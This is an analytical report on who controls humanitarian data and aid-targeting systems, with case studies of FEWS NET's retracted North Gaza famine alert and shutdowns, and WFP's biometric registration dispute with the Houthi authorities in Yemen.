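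China overstates the vagueness. The Commission's commentary describes both acceptable and suspect refusals, and draws on the tests in the Oxford Guidance. But it leaves open who decides whether a refusal is arbitrary, a question that Malaysia and Ireland raised. China accepts that a wartime duty not to refuse aid arbitrarily is gaining recognition. If its amendment succeeds, the new treaty would leave governments freer to refuse help after an earthquake than during a war, although human rights law would still apply.

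### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on detecting and containing the international spread of disease. WHO's member states amended them in June 2024, creating a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO's director-general can declare. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

When WHO declares an emergency, its director-general issues temporary recommendations. The Regulations define these as non-binding advice, so the declaration does not put WHO in charge. WHO can ask a government to verify reports of an outbreak and offer to help assess it. If the government declines the help, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. When a state's measures significantly disrupt travel or trade, WHO can ask for the evidence behind them and ask the state to reconsider.

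WHO cannot force a country to admit investigators, reopen a border, or start or stop using a contact-tracing app. It can withdraw a forecasting tool that it runs, but if a health ministry has its own copy, WHO can only advise the ministry to stop using it.

### Immunity for people and data

The UN has legal immunities that most other aid organisations lack. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations covers bodies such as WFP and UNHCR, and a parallel 1947 convention covers specialised agencies such as WHO. States that have joined them may not enter UN premises without permission, and their courts have no power over the organisation unless it waives its immunity. The UN's property is immune from search and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever holds it, and its archives are inviolable.

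A government may still withdraw its consent and tell an agency to close its operation, as long as it does not do so arbitrarily, but it may not seize the agency's servers as the staff leave. Lebanon, for example, had to negotiate for UNHCR's data on Syrian refugees.

The distinction matters because the data can outlast the operation. Devidal (2024), a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns in *Lost in digital translation* that others can repurpose humanitarian data to watch or persecute the people it describes. Switching off a registration system does not remove that danger while a copy of the database exists.

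The legal protection also has gaps. Armed movements have not signed the conventions, and soldiers can take a laptop even when the law forbids it. If the agency has given a ministry a copy of the database, the UN's immunity does not restrict what officials do with that copy. Data on a commercial cloud should remain protected, since the immunity covers UN property even when someone else holds it. But the cloud company's own government may still demand the data, and the agency has to rely on the company to object.

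Most NGOs have to obey the courts and police of the countries where they work. A judge can order an NGO to hand over its files, and a ministry can cancel its registration. The International Committee of the Red Cross is an exception because it has negotiated immunities with many governments. When a UN agency hires an NGO to run a ranking system, the safety of the records may depend on which organization holds them.

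### Donors, companies and individuals

In some circumstances, the host government must justify refusing aid, but donors face no similar requirement when they withdraw it. The International Law Commission does not recognise a legal duty to offer aid. Its draft would require a donor state to give notice and consult before ending assistance, but not to continue it.

A donor's other powers come from the grant agreement, which can allow the donor to specify what the money is for, require reports or a particular software system, suspend payments, and recover funds the agency misused. UN agencies generally allow only their own auditors to examine their accounts, so donors often have less access to these accounts than to those of NGOs. A grant agreement binds the agency that signed it, but cannot oblige a host government or armed group to let the resulting system operate.

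The law of relief gives suppliers no special standing. A company may suspend an agency's account if its contract or its home country's law allows it. Regulators act as part of the state, so limits on the state apply to them too. They can order companies and NGOs to stop processing data, as Norway's data protection authority did with a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. However, they cannot enforce such an order against a UN agency that claims immunity.

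Affected people have their clearest individual rights under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to a charity established in the EU even when it registers people in Africa or Asia. People can ask to see their data, correct mistakes and, in some cases, have the data erased. They also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, but people are usually still entitled to human review when one applies.

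A system can fall under this rule even if a person signs the final decision. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to an aid ranking that staff routinely follow, although the court was not considering humanitarian aid.

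These rights help with errors in a person's record more than with errors in the formula. The right to correct data would help the divided country's herding family if their record listed ten goats and they had three. It would do less if the number was right but the model assigned the wrong value to dying animals. The family can also ask the charity to restrict its use of their data while it checks a reported mistake, but they could miss a meal if the next ration depends on the same data.

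UN agencies do not accept that the EU regulation binds them. They apply their own data policies, which usually let people request access to their data and corrections to it, but leave complaints to internal UN procedures. Neither system gives individuals the right to halt a ranking for everyone.

### From refusing the operation to instructing the software

A ministry might argue that, because it may refuse the whole operation, it may also admit it on condition that the software follows the ministry's orders. Parts of the law seem to support this. The ICRC's *Photo book 75th anniversary exhibition of the Geneva Conventions* (2025) describes the passage of relief as subject to the parties' "right of control". The International Law Commission says a state's control over how relief is carried out is not undue interference. Its draft articles let the affected state set conditions and require outside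 agencies to obey national law.

But a state may not use conditions on relief to do what it could not lawfully do by refusing relief. For example, it may not order a model to give a district's residents low scores because of their ethnicity, just as it may not keep food from them for that reason. The Commission requires conditions to respect humanity, neutrality and impartiality and to take account of people's identified needs.

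Akande and Gillard also list three purposes for controlling relief in wartime: searching cargo for weapons, keeping convoys away from fighting, and checking that supplies meet health standards. The parties may also insist that an impartial organisation supervise distribution so that the aid reaches the right people. These powers help a government make sure that food is going to civilians, but do not let it choose which civilians should be fed.

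An agency that accepted such an order would also weaken its legal position, because the rules on relief protect only operations that are exclusively humanitarian and impartial. In the divided country, once the ranking favoured the government's supporters, the armed movement would have a lawful reason to turn the trucks away.

The state can still impose some conditions that affect software. Relief workers must not share military information, so a government could reasonably object to a hunger map that showed where its troops were camped. It could also require relief agencies to store personal data securely or to get approval for a system that recommends doses of medicine. One way to judge a condition is to ask whether the ministry could lawfully impose it on a clerk working from a paper list. For example, a ministry that could not lawfully tell the clerk to cross out a village cannot lawfully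 tell a programmer to remove it from the system.

When the ministry runs the system itself, it is the deploying agency and can change the software without asking anyone. The rules on consent and conditions concern outside assistance. Human rights law, the country's constitution and, in wartime, the law of war still limit what the ministry may do, but people who object will often have to take their case to that government's courts.

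### A ministry orders an agency to drop a district

Suppose the government of the divided country controls a hungry district and tells a UN agency to remove that district from the agency's targeting model. Under the rules above, whether the order is lawful depends largely on the government's reason for giving it.

| The ministry's reason | Probable legal position | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
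| The government is already feeding the district | Lawful, if the food is sufficient and reaches people impartially | Verify this, then send the food elsewhere |
| The army expects two weeks of fighting there | May justify a temporary halt to deliveries | Keep the district in the model and set a date to return |
| An armed group is stealing the food | Justifies inspections and supervision; a complete ban may go too far | Offer independent monitoring |
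| People there support the enemy | Unlawful discrimination or collective punishment | Refuse to change the ranking |
| None given | Presumed arbitrary until the ministry explains | Ask for reasons in writing |

The answer can depend on who controls the district and whether there is a war. If a foreign army occupied the district, the occupying government could not refuse relief while people lacked supplies, but it could choose a different impartial organisation to deliver it. If the armed movement held the district, then on Akande and Gillard's reading the recognised government would still have a say, but it would have fewer acceptable reasons to refuse. After a flood in peacetime, the same questions would arise under draft articles that are not yet binding.

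The ministry may also be entitled to exclude one agency while letting another continue. In Akande and Gillard's view, the test is whether civilians' needs remain unmet. The ministry could therefore lawfully withdraw a UN agency's access to the district if a local charity could feed everyone there.

If a UN agency refuses the order, the ministry cannot use the country's courts to make it rewrite the model. But the ministry can delay visas, hold trucks at a checkpoint or threaten to end the programme across the country. The law forbids such pressure when it serves an unlawful aim, but the agency may have to choose between losing one district and losing them all before anyone has ruled. An NGO in the same position could also face a court order.

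Even when the ministry has a valid reason to close the district, the agency does not need to remove the district from the model. The score measures need, while the delivery plan also accounts for where trucks can go. The agency can leave the score unchanged and mark the district "in need, no access". If it sets the score to zero, donors will see a district that needs nothing, and the next funding appeal will leave out its people. Keeping the score lets the agency report how many people the closure affects and resume deliveries when the road reopens.

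## The donor: the shutdowns of the famine warning system FEWS NET

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which forecasts hunger in nearly 30 countries, shows how much a donor can do when it is free to stop paying without giving a reason. USAID set it up in the 1980s after famines in East and West Africa and funded it until the Trump administration closed the agency. The State Department is now responsible for FEWS NET's coverage. Between December 2024 and August 2026, US officials had FEWS NET withdraw an alert, shut down the whole system for almost five months, and paused its reports on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen.

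### How FEWS NET makes a forecast

Most of the automation comes at the start. Satellites record rainfall and the state of crops and pasture, and US government scientists run computer models that forecast the coming season. According to Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*, FEWS NET's food security analysts, most of them social scientists, use the images and forecasts to draft assumptions about the weather, and a team of climate scientists reviews these assumptions every month. The analysts add market prices, harvest reports, conflict records, counts of displaced people and nutrition surveys.

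Analysts do the rest of the work, repeating the eight steps in FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* every four months. They choose the area and period, classify current hunger, and write down what they expect to happen to rainfall, prices, fighting and aid. They then work out how this would affect poor households' income and food, and classify first the households and then the whole area for the next eight months. Finally, they list events that could change the result. The main outlooks appear in February, June and October, with shorter updates in the other months.

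The analysts use the scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed body that also publishes its own analyses. The scale runs from phase 1 to phase 5, which is famine. The thresholds for famine include two deaths a day for every 10,000 people and acute malnutrition in 30% of young children.

FEWS NET's Somalia outlook for June 2026, *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), shows where analysts use judgement. Forecasters expected a strong El Niño and heavy rain from October. The analysts thought floods like those of 2023 were most likely, which would leave much of the south in phase 4 (emergency). But they also judged floods on the scale of 1997 or 2019 credible, and these would probably bring famine. They therefore announced a "risk of Famine", a phrase that FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2021) reserves for cases where famine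 is not the most likely outcome but a credible alternative scenario would lead to it.

FEWS NET is therefore closer to a research institute with good satellite data than to an AI system. But a donor could have the same control over AI, because a fully automated forecast would also need money, a website and permission to publish. To correct an error, engineers could enter a new population figure into a model and rerun it in minutes, whereas FEWS NET's analysts have to reconsider a chain of judgements.

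Many aid decisions depend on FEWS NET's forecasts. Relief agencies use them to choose between cash and vouchers or to decide where to store food, according to Chase-Lubitz's *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* (Devex, 2025). In 2024 USAID used them to help pick the towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains that would receive food by air, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The US government also uses them to help decide how much food to buy from American farmers. It bought $2.1 billion worth in 2023.

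### The north Gaza alert

In early October 2024 the Israeli army began a large operation in North Gaza, the northernmost of the Gaza Strip's five governorates, and very little food got in. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024), published in November, estimated that 75,000 to 95,000 people had been cut off from food supplies for at least 40 days. Nobody could collect data there any longer, so the analysts inferred the population's condition from how long it had gone without food.

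On 23 December FEWS NET issued a stronger alert. It expected two to 15 people a day to be dying of starvation and related illness at some point between January and March unless Israel changed its policy. The US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, responded the next day that the alert relied on "outdated and inaccurate" data. He put the remaining population at 7,000 to 15,000, not 65,000 to 75,000. According to Israel Hayom (2024), Lew cited an Israeli military estimate of 5,000 to 9,000 and an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

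FEWS NET removed the alert from its website within hours, a USAID spokesperson told Jewish Insider (2024). USAID then confirmed that it had asked for the retraction, according to the Associated Press report *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024). The agency said it had read the alert before publication, noticed discrepancies in the population estimates and some other data, and asked FEWS NET to explain how these affected the forecast. The agency also said that it asked before Lew spoke, and that FEWS NET published the alert without resolving the concerns.

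Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, thought USAID was letting politics interfere because a famine would embarrass a government the United States was arming. Scott Paul of Oxfam America took no position on the data but objected that an ambassador had used political power to undermine an expert body. FEWS NET's officials did not answer Knickmeyer's questions.

Lew was probably right that far fewer than 65,000 people remained, since the UN and Israeli estimates both supported this. But FEWS NET had already given both the November figure of 65,000 to 75,000 and a newer one of 10,000 to 15,000 in its alert, according to The Forward's *US ambassador to Israel calls Gaza famine warning ‘inaccurate,’ prompting review*, and had said that its finding would hold even if only 10,000 people remained.

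The death forecast is consistent with that. FEWS NET gave a range of two to 15 deaths a day. The famine threshold is two deaths a day per 10,000 people, which would mean two deaths a day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in a population of 75,000. The analysts seem to have kept the death rate at the famine threshold and let the number of deaths vary with the population.

But a smaller population can also lower the death rate, because fewer people share whatever food arrives. Aid groups said only a dozen trucks of food and water had got through since about October. Suppose each truck carried 15 tonnes of food and a person needs half a kilogram a day. Over the 79 days of the siege, these deliveries would have met 6% of the needs of 75,000 people, 46% of the needs of 10,000 and 91% of the needs of 5,000. This overstates the supply for those who stayed, since many of their neighbours had left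 only in the last few weeks and had eaten from the same deliveries. Still, the Israeli estimate was entirely below the 10,000 that FEWS NET had considered, so USAID had grounds to ask for another calculation.

Better evidence was hard to get, partly because Israel, a party to the dispute, restricted access to the besieged areas. By 24 December, Israeli authorities had rejected 48 of the UN's 52 attempts that month to arrange access, according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 24 December 2024* (2024). A government can prolong uncertainty about a head count it disputes by keeping out the people who could do the counting.

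Later data did not settle who was right. A ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and more food came in, so the conditions FEWS NET had assumed for January to March did not last. In August 2025, FEWS NET (2025) and the IPC jointly found famine under way or approaching in three of Gaza's governorates, and FEWS NET thought famine was possible in North Gaza too. The finding shows that the danger of famine in Gaza was real, but it came after eight more months of war and restrictions than the disputed forecast.

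### Correcting an error and suppressing a finding

A donor should be able to point out a wrong number but not to suppress a conclusion it dislikes. Outsiders can mistake one for the other, because a donor that wants to suppress a finding can nearly always find some error in it. Several kinds of evidence help to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Points to correction | Points to suppression | North Gaza, December 2024 |
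|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Specific written comments before any political complaint | Technical objections that follow the complaint | USAID says it commented first; the removal followed Lew's statement |
| Effect of the new figure | The conclusion changes | The conclusion stays the same | FEWS NET said it held at 10,000 people, but Israel's estimate was lower |
| Remedy | A note or a revised report | Removal of the whole report | Removal, with a review promised for January |
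| Consistency | The donor applies the same standard everywhere | It objects only when a finding hurts an ally | Unclear |

What matters most is whether the forecast still holds with the new figure of 7,000 people, because other experts can check that without knowing anyone's motives. USAID was right to demand a change if the forecast fails, but if it holds, the population figure was a poor reason to remove the alert.

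On the available evidence, USAID had a reasonable technical question but chose too strong a remedy. FEWS NET could have kept the alert available and added a note, the lower estimates and the calculation for 5,000 people. USAID's dated written comments would help show whether the objection came before the political pressure. A revised alert would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether FEWS NET ever issued one.

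Someone other than the donor could also have judged the dispute. The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, checks famine classifications and reviewed the joint finding of August 2025. FEWS NET and USAID could have agreed in advance to send disputes to the committee and to leave an alert online, marked as contested, until it answered. This would be a version of the arbiter that MPAC proposes for parties with no authority over each other. The committee would have had to work quickly, since a ruling that took three months would have come after most of the period covered by the December forecast.

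### The aid freeze of 2025

FEWS NET went offline on 30 January 2025, this time without any dispute over a forecast. The new Trump administration had frozen foreign aid for 90 days to check whether it served an "America First" agenda, and the American Institutes for Research, the contractor that managed the site, took it down under the resulting stop-work order. The administration had issued a waiver for "lifesaving" aid on 28 January, but the waiver listed food, medicine and shelter, and aid officials told Chase-Lubitz they had no guidance on what it covered.

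Users lost access to the website's archive, the data warehouse and the tool for exploring it, as well as new forecasts. Staff email also stopped working. One aid official compared FEWS NET to the Bible, and another said there was no alternative to it. Both spoke anonymously on the first day, so their remarks show how much agencies relied on the system but not how they managed without it.

The shutdown lasted until June, longer than the 90-day review was supposed to take. It included February, when FEWS NET normally publishes the first of its three main outlooks. In announcing its return, FEWS NET (2025) called the shutdown a "brief pause", but said that full coverage would take further months to restore and that its teams had gaps in their data to fill. Satellite images from those months still exist, but a sorghum price that nobody recorded in March is much harder to recover. Such gaps also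 affect later forecasts, which compare current prices with those of past years.

The same announcement carries a notice that information on the website is not official US government information and does not represent the government's views. That wording gives the analysts some editorial independence, but it could not keep the site running. The US government could stop the work it was paying for, so it did not need a formal right to have the system decommissioned, a donor power discussed under the SAFE AI framework.

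The number of people harmed by the shutdown is hard to estimate because the freeze stopped aid programmes and forecasts at the same time. If people went hungry that spring because food did not arrive, the missing forecasts were only one possible cause. A fair estimate would need to identify decisions that agencies made late or wrongly, even though they had food to distribute, because they lacked FEWS NET's analysis.

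### Missing countries

The later interruptions were narrower. FEWS NET has not reported on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025, according to NPR. In early August 2026 Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International and a former senior USAID official, looked up Somalia on the website and found a grey outline instead of the coloured map. On 14 August FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular brief on where food aid needs would peak.

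The August brief omitted countries with large needs. In an earlier brief, FEWS NET (2026) expected 115 to 125 million people across the countries it covers to need food aid in December 2026, with more than 10% of them in Yemen and 5% to 10% in Afghanistan. In its June outlook, it expected the number in need in Somalia to peak at 6 to 7 million. Together the three countries would account for at least 23 million people. A reader who takes the August brief as a complete ranking would underestimate global need and might send money elsewhere.

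Anyone could still use the existing forecasts, however. The June outlooks for Somalia and Yemen, the latter titled *Seasonal gains insufficient to improve Emergency (IPC Phase 4) outcomes* (2026), run to January 2027. But the pause left users without the updates they needed to check whether the June assumptions were still sound. These updates mattered in Somalia because the outlook depended on how severe the autumn floods would be, and forecasters learn more about that each month.

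The State Department told NPR that reporting on particular countries had always risen and fallen with "shifts in need, policy priorities, access, cost-efficiency, and other factors". Need cannot explain the pause in Somalia, where FEWS NET had just warned of famine. Access may be part of the reason, because fighting limits data collection there, but the analysts still produced a detailed outlook in June. Cost is a plausible reason for a programme on a reduced budget, although the department gave no figures.

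The remaining possible explanation is policy priorities. The United States had cut aid to all three countries, and in January 2026 it froze nearly all of its humanitarian aid to Somalia after accusing Somali officials of seizing food and destroying a warehouse that WFP used. Konyndyk argued that continued reporting would have documented the damage from those cuts, and that the administration did not want its own system to reveal it. No public document establishes that motive. But a donor that has withdrawn aid from a country has an interest in how much hunger is reported there, which is a reason not to let it choose which countries appear on the map.

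On 31 August, after former USAID staff and the Rockefeller Foundation objected, the State Department told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. It is unclear whether it did.

The total shutdown of 2025 was obvious on the day it happened. A missing country is easier to overlook, especially when it is dropped from a table rather than left blank on a map. FEWS NET could reduce that risk with little effort by keeping every country in its tables and marking those it had stopped assessing, with the date and the reason.

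### What other systems could replace

In 2026 agencies had two other sources, the IPC's own analyses and WFP's HungerMap. The IPC filled much of the gap in Somalia. In September, its *SOMALIA* (2026) projected that 5.4 million people would face crisis levels of hunger or worse between October and December, and warned that displaced people in the city of Baidoa could face famine if floods were severe. The November update, also titled *SOMALIA* (2026), lowered the total to 5.3 million and withdrew the famine warning because the severe floods had not come.

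But the replacement came late. Reuters' *Thousands of displaced in southwest Somalia could be in famine by year-end* (2026) reported the IPC's warning on 23 September, about a week before the danger period began. FEWS NET had described the same flood risk in an outlook based on information up to 25 June. Three months is enough time to ship grain and move it inland before roads flood, while a week is enough only to redirect food already in the country. The IPC's famine warning was also narrower, covering the camps in Baidoa, while FEWS NET had included camps in three other towns and farming areas across the south. The worst floods did not happen, so the season did not show which assessment of the risk was better.

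The gap in coverage was larger in Yemen. FEWS NET covered both sides of the front line there. Its *Yemen Key Message Update November 2025* (2025), for example, tracked food aid in the Houthi-ruled north and in the areas under the recognised government. The IPC's June 2026 analysis covered only the government's areas, where FAO (2026), the UN's food and agriculture agency, reported that about 5 million people, or 47% of the population there, were in crisis or worse. NPR mistakenly described the same 5 million as nearly half of the entire country. The mistake shows how easily a total can omit people in an area that nobody has assessed.

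In Gaza, the IPC continued its work after FEWS NET stopped. The IPC's late 2025 analysis, which included projections to April 2026, found 1.6 million people, or 77% of the population, facing high levels of food insecurity, according to UNICEF. But when UN agencies drafted their global hunger outlook for June to November 2026, they had no Gaza projection for those months, Onmanorama (2026) reported.

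HungerMap could replace some of the missing monthly updates, but it may not be able to replace the analysts' scenarios of what would have to go wrong for a famine to occur. Aid workers who use FEWS NET told NPR that it was the best source they had.

The harm from the 2026 gap is as hard to measure as the harm from the freeze. Konyndyk said WFP now feeds 350,000 Somalis a month on half rations, down from about 2 million when it had US funding, and UNICEF counted 205 closed clinics for malnourished children. Those losses resulted from the aid cuts rather than the missing forecasts.

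A second warning system protects users best when no single party can block both systems. FEWS NET depends on its donor, the US government. The IPC works through consensus among organisations in each country, usually including its government, and governments are often reluctant to admit to a famine because doing so may frighten investors. FEWS NET's *Monitoring & forecasting acute food insecurity for over 40 years* explains that FEWS NET follows the IPC's methods but can publish without that consensus. Each system can therefore publish findings that the government with power over the other would prefer to keep quiet. An agency that replaced FEWS NET with the IPC would escape the donor's veto but become more exposed to the host government's.

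FEWS NET and the IPC are less independent in their data. FEWS NET's Somalia outlook relied on nutrition and household surveys by WFP, the research group REACH and the country's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit, and the IPC draws on many of the same surveys. An error in one survey could mislead both systems, as in the earlier example of four parties who all trust the same field report. If fighting or a government order stopped the surveys, both systems would lose that evidence at once.

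Other donors could protect the archive for much less than a second network would cost. If a university or a UN agency had held a current public copy of FEWS NET's data in January 2025, users would have kept access to decades of prices and past forecasts when the website went offline. But to produce the February outlook, another donor would have had to pay the analysts and price collectors before they moved to other jobs.

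## The authority in control of territory: fingerprint registration in Yemen

Registering people's fingerprints requires staff with scanners in every town, and whoever controls the towns can keep them out. Forecasting hunger depends less on such access, because analysts can work partly from satellite images without anyone's permission. The Houthi movement, which seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014, controls northern Yemen and rules most of the country's population. WFP wanted a biometric register in the north to check who received its food. Its dispute with the Houthis over the register led it to suspend food aid in Sana'a in 2019, and later conflicts over recipient lists, money and detained staff ended its work in the north.

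### How biometric matching works

At registration, staff record a person's details and scan their fingers. Software reduces each scan to a template, a list of the points where the skin's ridges end or split. It then compares the new template with every template in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the software flags a possible duplicate, and staff compare photographs, names and addresses to decide whether one person has registered twice. Systems that use irises or faces follow the same steps.

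When someone collects food, the software does a simpler check, comparing the scanned fingerprint with the one template stored under their name. Like UNHCR's registration tools, this system only matches identities, but a more advanced system that relied on local staff and devices would face the same obstacles.

The software can wrongly match scans from two different people (a *false match*) or fail to match two scans of the same person (a *false rejection*). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections.

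False matches matter most at registration because the number of comparisons is so large. WFP planned to register 9 million people in Houthi areas, which makes about 40 trillion possible pairs. Even if the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, staff would have to examine some 40,000 false alarms. At one pair in a million, there would be 40 million, too many to review. Large registers therefore combine prints from several fingers or add iris scans. If staff wrongly classed a family as a duplicate, it could lose its ration.

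A false rejection occurs when the scanner fails to match a person to their own stored fingerprints. At registration, this error lets someone enrol twice. At the food counter, it turns away a person entitled to food, often someone whose fingertips are worn from age or manual work. If in Sana'a one person collected food for each family of seven and the scanner wrongly rejected 1% of these collectors, about 1,200 families a month would be refused food they were entitled to. Staff could override the scanner, but dishonest staff could use the same override to release food to anyone.

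### The missing food

WFP began formal talks with the Houthi authorities about biometric registration in December 2017, a year before it publicly accused a local partner of fraud. In slides for its executive board, WFP (2019) reported that monitors had found food missing at seven distribution centres in Sana'a, all managed by a local partner under the Houthi-run education ministry. An estimated 1,200 tonnes of food might have left storage in August and September 2018 for people not on WFP's lists. Of the intended recipients surveyed there, 60% said they had received nothing. In the northern governorate of Saada, people served by the same partner were getting a third of their ration.

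The 1,200 tonnes were less than 1% of the food WFP distributed across Yemen in an average two-month period that year. But monitors visited only a third of distribution points in 2018, so total losses were probably larger. David Beasley, then WFP's director, told the Security Council that food also went astray in government areas, but that the government cooperated in fixing the problem (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2019).

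Beasley also described people in Sana'a who said they had received no food, although their thumbprints were on the distribution list. A scanner would have made this fraud harder, because an ink print proves little unless someone compares it with the person's finger. The evidence from Sana'a concerned stolen rations more than double registration, so checking fingerprints when people collected food mattered more than searching for duplicates. Scanners could not prevent theft from a warehouse, but their records could reveal a gap between the food sent to a centre and the food people collected.

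Fingerprint matching also could not fix a list that left out the neediest families, so WFP wanted to choose recipients independently as well as scan their fingerprints.

### The 2019 dispute

The Houthi authorities signed agreements on registration, selection and biometrics on 28 December 2018 and 15 January 2019, and their humanitarian coordination office publicly approved the new system. In April, however, the authorities objected. *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) reports that Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people after realising that the system bypassed their supervision.

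Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior Houthi leader, said that WFP's insistence on controlling the data broke Yemeni law. The Houthi movement wanted the Social Welfare Fund, a Yemeni agency based in Sana'a, to run the registration. It also questioned WFP's neutrality because WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against the Houthis. Al-Houthi said the movement had proposed distribution cards, or cash instead of food, and that WFP had refused.

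These objections had some substance. Under UN immunity, the movement would have had to allow WFP to keep a register of 9 million people that Houthi officials could not inspect. A list of names, fingerprints and locations would also be useful to an enemy's intelligence service. A suspicion of spying fits the objections about data control and Gulf money, though the public complaints in El Yaakoubi and Barrington's account concern law, supervision and funding. Arab News' *UN food agency shutting down in Houthi-held northern Yemen* reported that the movement later accused detained UN staff of spying, without offering evidence. The UN denied the accusation.

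The Houthi proposals would have solved only part of WFP's problem. Giving people cash instead of food would have prevented theft from grain stores, but officials could still have put false names on the list of recipients. Cards would have had the same weakness if the people issuing them were cheating. A register run by the Social Welfare Fund would have left control with the authorities WFP was trying to check.

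WFP warned publicly in May that it might suspend aid in phases. WFP's *World Food Programme to consider suspension of aid in Houthi-controlled areas* (2019) says some Houthi leaders were working closely with the agency while others had broken assurances. On 17 June Beasley told the Security Council that a third of people surveyed in Saada had received no food in April, and that the authorities there had blocked 66% of monitoring visits by WFP staff and 79% of those by outside monitors.

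Three days later WFP suspended general food rations in the city of Sana'a, affecting 850,000 people, about 8% of those it was feeding in Yemen. It continued its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing women. According to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*, distributions could resume as soon as the authorities agreed to independent selection of recipients and biometric registration, even if the registration was not yet finished.

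The authorities responded with a media campaign that accused WFP of sending rotten food, according to The New Arab's *Houthi rebels blocked UN aid to thousands of Yemenis* (2019). Talks continued, and on 3 August the two sides signed an agreement. WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019) describes written assurances that WFP could bring in staff and equipment and reach every area where it needed to work. WFP would register 9 million people and give them smartcards. Food distribution in Sana'a resumed later that month, after a two-month break.

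### From a signed agreement to a closed operation

It is unclear how many of the 9 million WFP ever registered. The agreement did not let the agency decide on its own who should receive food. In 2023 WFP was short of money and wanted to cut the number of recipients in the north from 9.5 million to 6.5 million, keeping the neediest. After nearly a year of talks, the authorities had not agreed.

In December 2023 WFP announced a pause in general food distributions across the north, citing both the lack of an agreement and limited funding. Distributions had already stopped by November. The dispute over removing 3 million people from the list left all 9.5 million without general rations, although money might have run out for many of them anyway. WFP (2023) reported that it had only 7% of the funding it needed in Yemen for the first half of 2024.

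WFP later resumed food aid on a smaller scale, but the timeline in its *Yemen Annual Country Report 2025* shows that the operation then collapsed quickly. In January 2025 the authorities detained seven WFP employees, one of whom died in detention in February, and the UN suspended all its work in Saada. In March security forces seized a WFP warehouse there, and WFP halted shipments to the north. In April the United States, once a major donor, ended its funding for WFP's work in Yemen.

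WFP completed only two rounds of food aid in the north that year, the second in August. On 31 August security forces raided its offices and detained more staff, and in September WFP suspended all its work in Houthi areas. Re-registration of recipients there also stopped, only weeks after it had begun, according to Yemen Monitor. By mid-December WFP had finished collecting data for a new list in 32 government-held districts, but the same work in the north was still on hold.

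In January 2026, UN officials told reporters that WFP would close its northern operation and end the contracts of its remaining 365 staff there by the end of March, according to DW. One official blamed insecurity and a lack of funds. Global Issues' *Yemen* (2026) reported that the authorities still held 70 UN personnel at the end of November, 37 of them from WFP. WFP was expanding emergency aid in the south, where fighting had resumed in September and Houthi forces were reportedly approaching Aden, the government's base.

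### Two parties with a veto

As a de facto authority, the movement had fewer legal rights than a recognised government, but it controlled the roads, offices and checkpoints. Each party could withhold something the others needed.

| Party | What it could stop | What it could not achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Houthi authorities | Registration, monitoring visits, visas and lorries | WFP food distributed from a list they controlled |
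| WFP | Food shipments and distributions | Independent registration in the north |
| Donors | Funding | Access to the north |
| Families | Their own registration, at the risk of losing food | Either food or a safer register |

A threat to stop aid works only if the other side wants the aid to continue. In 2019 WFP was feeding about 10 million people across Yemen, so Houthi leaders who cared about public support had reason to keep the food coming. People who profited from stolen food had less reason to settle, because a working register would also have ended their income. This may help explain why WFP found some leaders cooperative and others obstructive. Because their interests differed, one leader's signature on an agreement could not guarantee that others would carry it out.

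By 2025 WFP had much less aid to withhold, because confirmed contributions to its work in Yemen had fallen from $610 million in 2024 to $166 million. Meanwhile the authorities had gained more power over WFP by detaining its staff. Newsday reported that in 2025, before the August raids, a WFP official said the agency could resume food aid for some 3 million people in Houthi areas if the authorities freed UN workers. This was a more basic condition than the safe register WFP had asked for earlier.

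### Whether to withhold food for a safeguard

WFP argued in its defence in 2019 that continuing to hand out food it could not track would make it complicit in the theft. "If we do nothing, does that mean we condone it?" Beasley asked the Security Council. An agency that lets an armed movement decide who eats also loses its impartiality, and donors may stop paying for food they believe feeds fighters.

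Whether an agency should suspend aid depends heavily on how much food is getting through. Alan Gelb, an economist at the Center for Global Development, said in *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* (Welsh, 2019) that an agency should not provide aid if none would reach the people who need it. If half was getting through, he said, a suspension would hurt those people, but continuing would mean accepting the theft of the other half.

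A rough calculation shows what WFP stood to gain from the register. If 40% of rations reached the right people without it, as the survey of the seven Sana'a centres suggested, suspending food for 850,000 people for two months would deprive them of 680,000 monthly rations. If 90% reached the right people with the register, and it covered 9 million people, they would receive 4.5 million more rations a month, making up the loss within a week. The seven centres were probably among the worst, however. If 80% of rations were already reaching the right people, the suspension would deprive them of 1.36 million rations and the register would add 900,000 a month, making up the loss in about six weeks.

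These figures support WFP's position only if the register goes into use across the north. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the expected saving in the second case would take 15 months to match the loss. If the authorities signed and then obstructed the work, families would have gone without food for nothing. The broken agreements of the previous winter gave WFP reason to doubt that the authorities would keep a new one.

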